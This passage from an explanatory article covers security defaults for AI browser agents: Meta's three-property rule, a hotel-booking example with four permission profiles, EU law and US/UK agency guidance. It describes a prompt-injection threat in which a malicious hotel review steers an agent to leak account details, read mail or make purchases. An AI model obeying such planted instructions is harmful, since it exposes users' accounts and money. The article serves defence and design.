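- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
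- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs "another reliable means of validation". The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta and on a similar rule for Chromium's code. Its third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes, so the rule also covers deleted files and unwanted purchases.

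Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like Willison's. The assistant can read the whole inbox and still count as having only A and B if it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or if a person checks each draft before it is sent.

Booking a hotel normally involves all three properties. Meta classes its example travel assistant as A and B because a person confirms every reservation or deposit and the assistant may not open web addresses it has written itself. The assistant still has the third property, but under supervision. Meta acknowledges that the design can fail if the user confirms without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers did when a dangerous command came up.

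Splitting the errand into two sessions avoids part of this problem. The agent first compares hotels in a browser with no logins, which combines A and C, as Meta's research assistant does. The user picks a hotel, and a new session signs in and books it. The model's input in the new session includes none of the earlier text, so malicious instructions in a review on the comparison site can't reach it. If the hotel's own page also carries reviews, the software would have to hide them from the model.

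The rule isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes or lesser harms such as false answers. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent with no private data can post abuse or fill a public form with rubbish if it follows instructions on a page.

### One hotel booking under four defaults

Suppose the agent reads a comparison site and three hotels' sites, then books a room at one of the hotels. The user has an account with that hotel, with a saved card, and their everyday browser is also signed in to their email. A guest review on the comparison site contains an attacker's instructions. The four profiles below are simplified and don't correspond exactly to any product.

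| Default | What works | Approvals | What the attacker could do without another "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged out: a separate browser with no accounts | Comparison at public prices; the user books | 0 | Distort the ranking, learn the travel dates or recommend a fake hotel site |
| One task: a separate browser, four named sites and one hotel login | The whole errand, including members' rates | 3: sites, login and booking | All of the above, and leak or change details in the hotel account |
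| Built-in safeguards: the user's own browser, automatic checks and a question before booking | The whole errand | 1: booking | Much the same if the checks work; if they fail, also read the mailbox and use other accounts |
| Everything allowed: the user's own browser, no checks | The whole errand | 0 | Use any signed-in account to read, send, delete or buy |

If the third profile also required approval for each new site, as ChatGPT's Chrome extension does by default, the user would see five prompts instead of one. The extra prompts might help a careful user notice a request to open the mailbox, but they would also make a tired user more likely to approve requests without reading them.

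Of the two profiles that require no approvals, one is the safest for the user's accounts and the other is the most dangerous, so the number of approval requests is a poor measure of protection. The harm a mistaken approval can cause matters more. In the one-task profile, someone who approves the booking without reading it may end up with the wrong room. In the third profile, a user who approves an unexpected request without thinking might give the attacker access to the mailbox.

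Because the logged-out profile leaves the booking to the user, they might type their card number into a fake hotel site that the agent recommended. They would be safer opening the hotel's site from a bookmark or typing its address themselves.

For booking a hotel, the best compromise seems to be an agent that starts logged out and, once the user picks a hotel, asks for permission to log in for that task only. The user approves the login and then the booking, already knowing why the agent is asking. This works less well for a task such as sorting an inbox, where private data and text from strangers are together from the start.

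### What European law requires

EU law doesn't set default permissions for browser agents by name, but three of its rules bear on them.

The oldest rule is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners. Since a 2009 amendment, it has allowed a company to store information on a user's device, or access information already there, only if the user has consented after receiving clear information. Consent is not required for access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. Each member state applies the article through its own law.

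The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in Planet49 (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. An assistant's maker therefore can't use a default setting to obtain the consent this article requires. When a user asks an agent to book a room, reading the hotel's page in their browser is probably necessary for the service. Collecting their browsing history to personalize later answers would be harder to defend. The dispute over the files that Claude Desktop placed in browsers' folders raises the same question of what the user had requested.

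A cloud browser keeps its cookies on the provider's computer, so the article probably applies less to them, even though they give access to the same accounts. The article may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the part on personal data into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, a company that decides how and why to process personal data must by default process only the data each specific purpose requires. The duty covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. Booking a hotel room rarely requires the contents of a mailbox, so the article fits well with narrow permissions. A maker could reply that an agent processes nothing from a mailbox that it can open but doesn't. No court seems to have settled that point.

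The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a rule on secure defaults. It covers software and devices sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. Manufacturers must supply them in a "secure by default configuration", unless the product is tailor-made for a business customer who agrees otherwise. Browsers are on the act's list of important products, and their makers must follow recognised standards or have an outside body assess the browsers. The act doesn't specify which settings are secure. That depends largely on the manufacturer's assessment of the risks, so a company could argue that its automatic checks are secure enough.

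Under the act as adopted, the requirement applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are covered only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards, and adding an agent to an old browser could well count as a substantial modification. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Apps and extensions probably fall within the act, but a service that people use only through a website generally doesn't. ChatGPT's cloud browser might therefore be covered when someone uses it through the desktop app but not through the website.

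Regulators have punished companies for defaults before. In 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok 345 million euros, partly for making children's accounts public by default. In January 2022, the French authority announced fines of 150 million euros for Google and 60 million for Facebook because they made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. No European regulator appears to have published a decision on an AI assistant's default browser or network permissions.

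### Guidance from the US and the UK

American and British agencies have issued advice instead of binding rules, and they address it to organisations. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to consider whether a less risky tool could do a repetitive task, or whether the task needs doing at all. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the agencies' preference for "risk containment over efficiency gains".

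In its own guidance, the NCSC tells organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security* reports that it also recommends secure default configurations. In August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre went further on outbound traffic and advised organisations to deny network connections by default where possible, use allowlists, and not rely only on the safeguards built into a model.

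Anthropic's network defaults match that advice for new Enterprise organisations. Individual subscribers get the allowlist without the denial.
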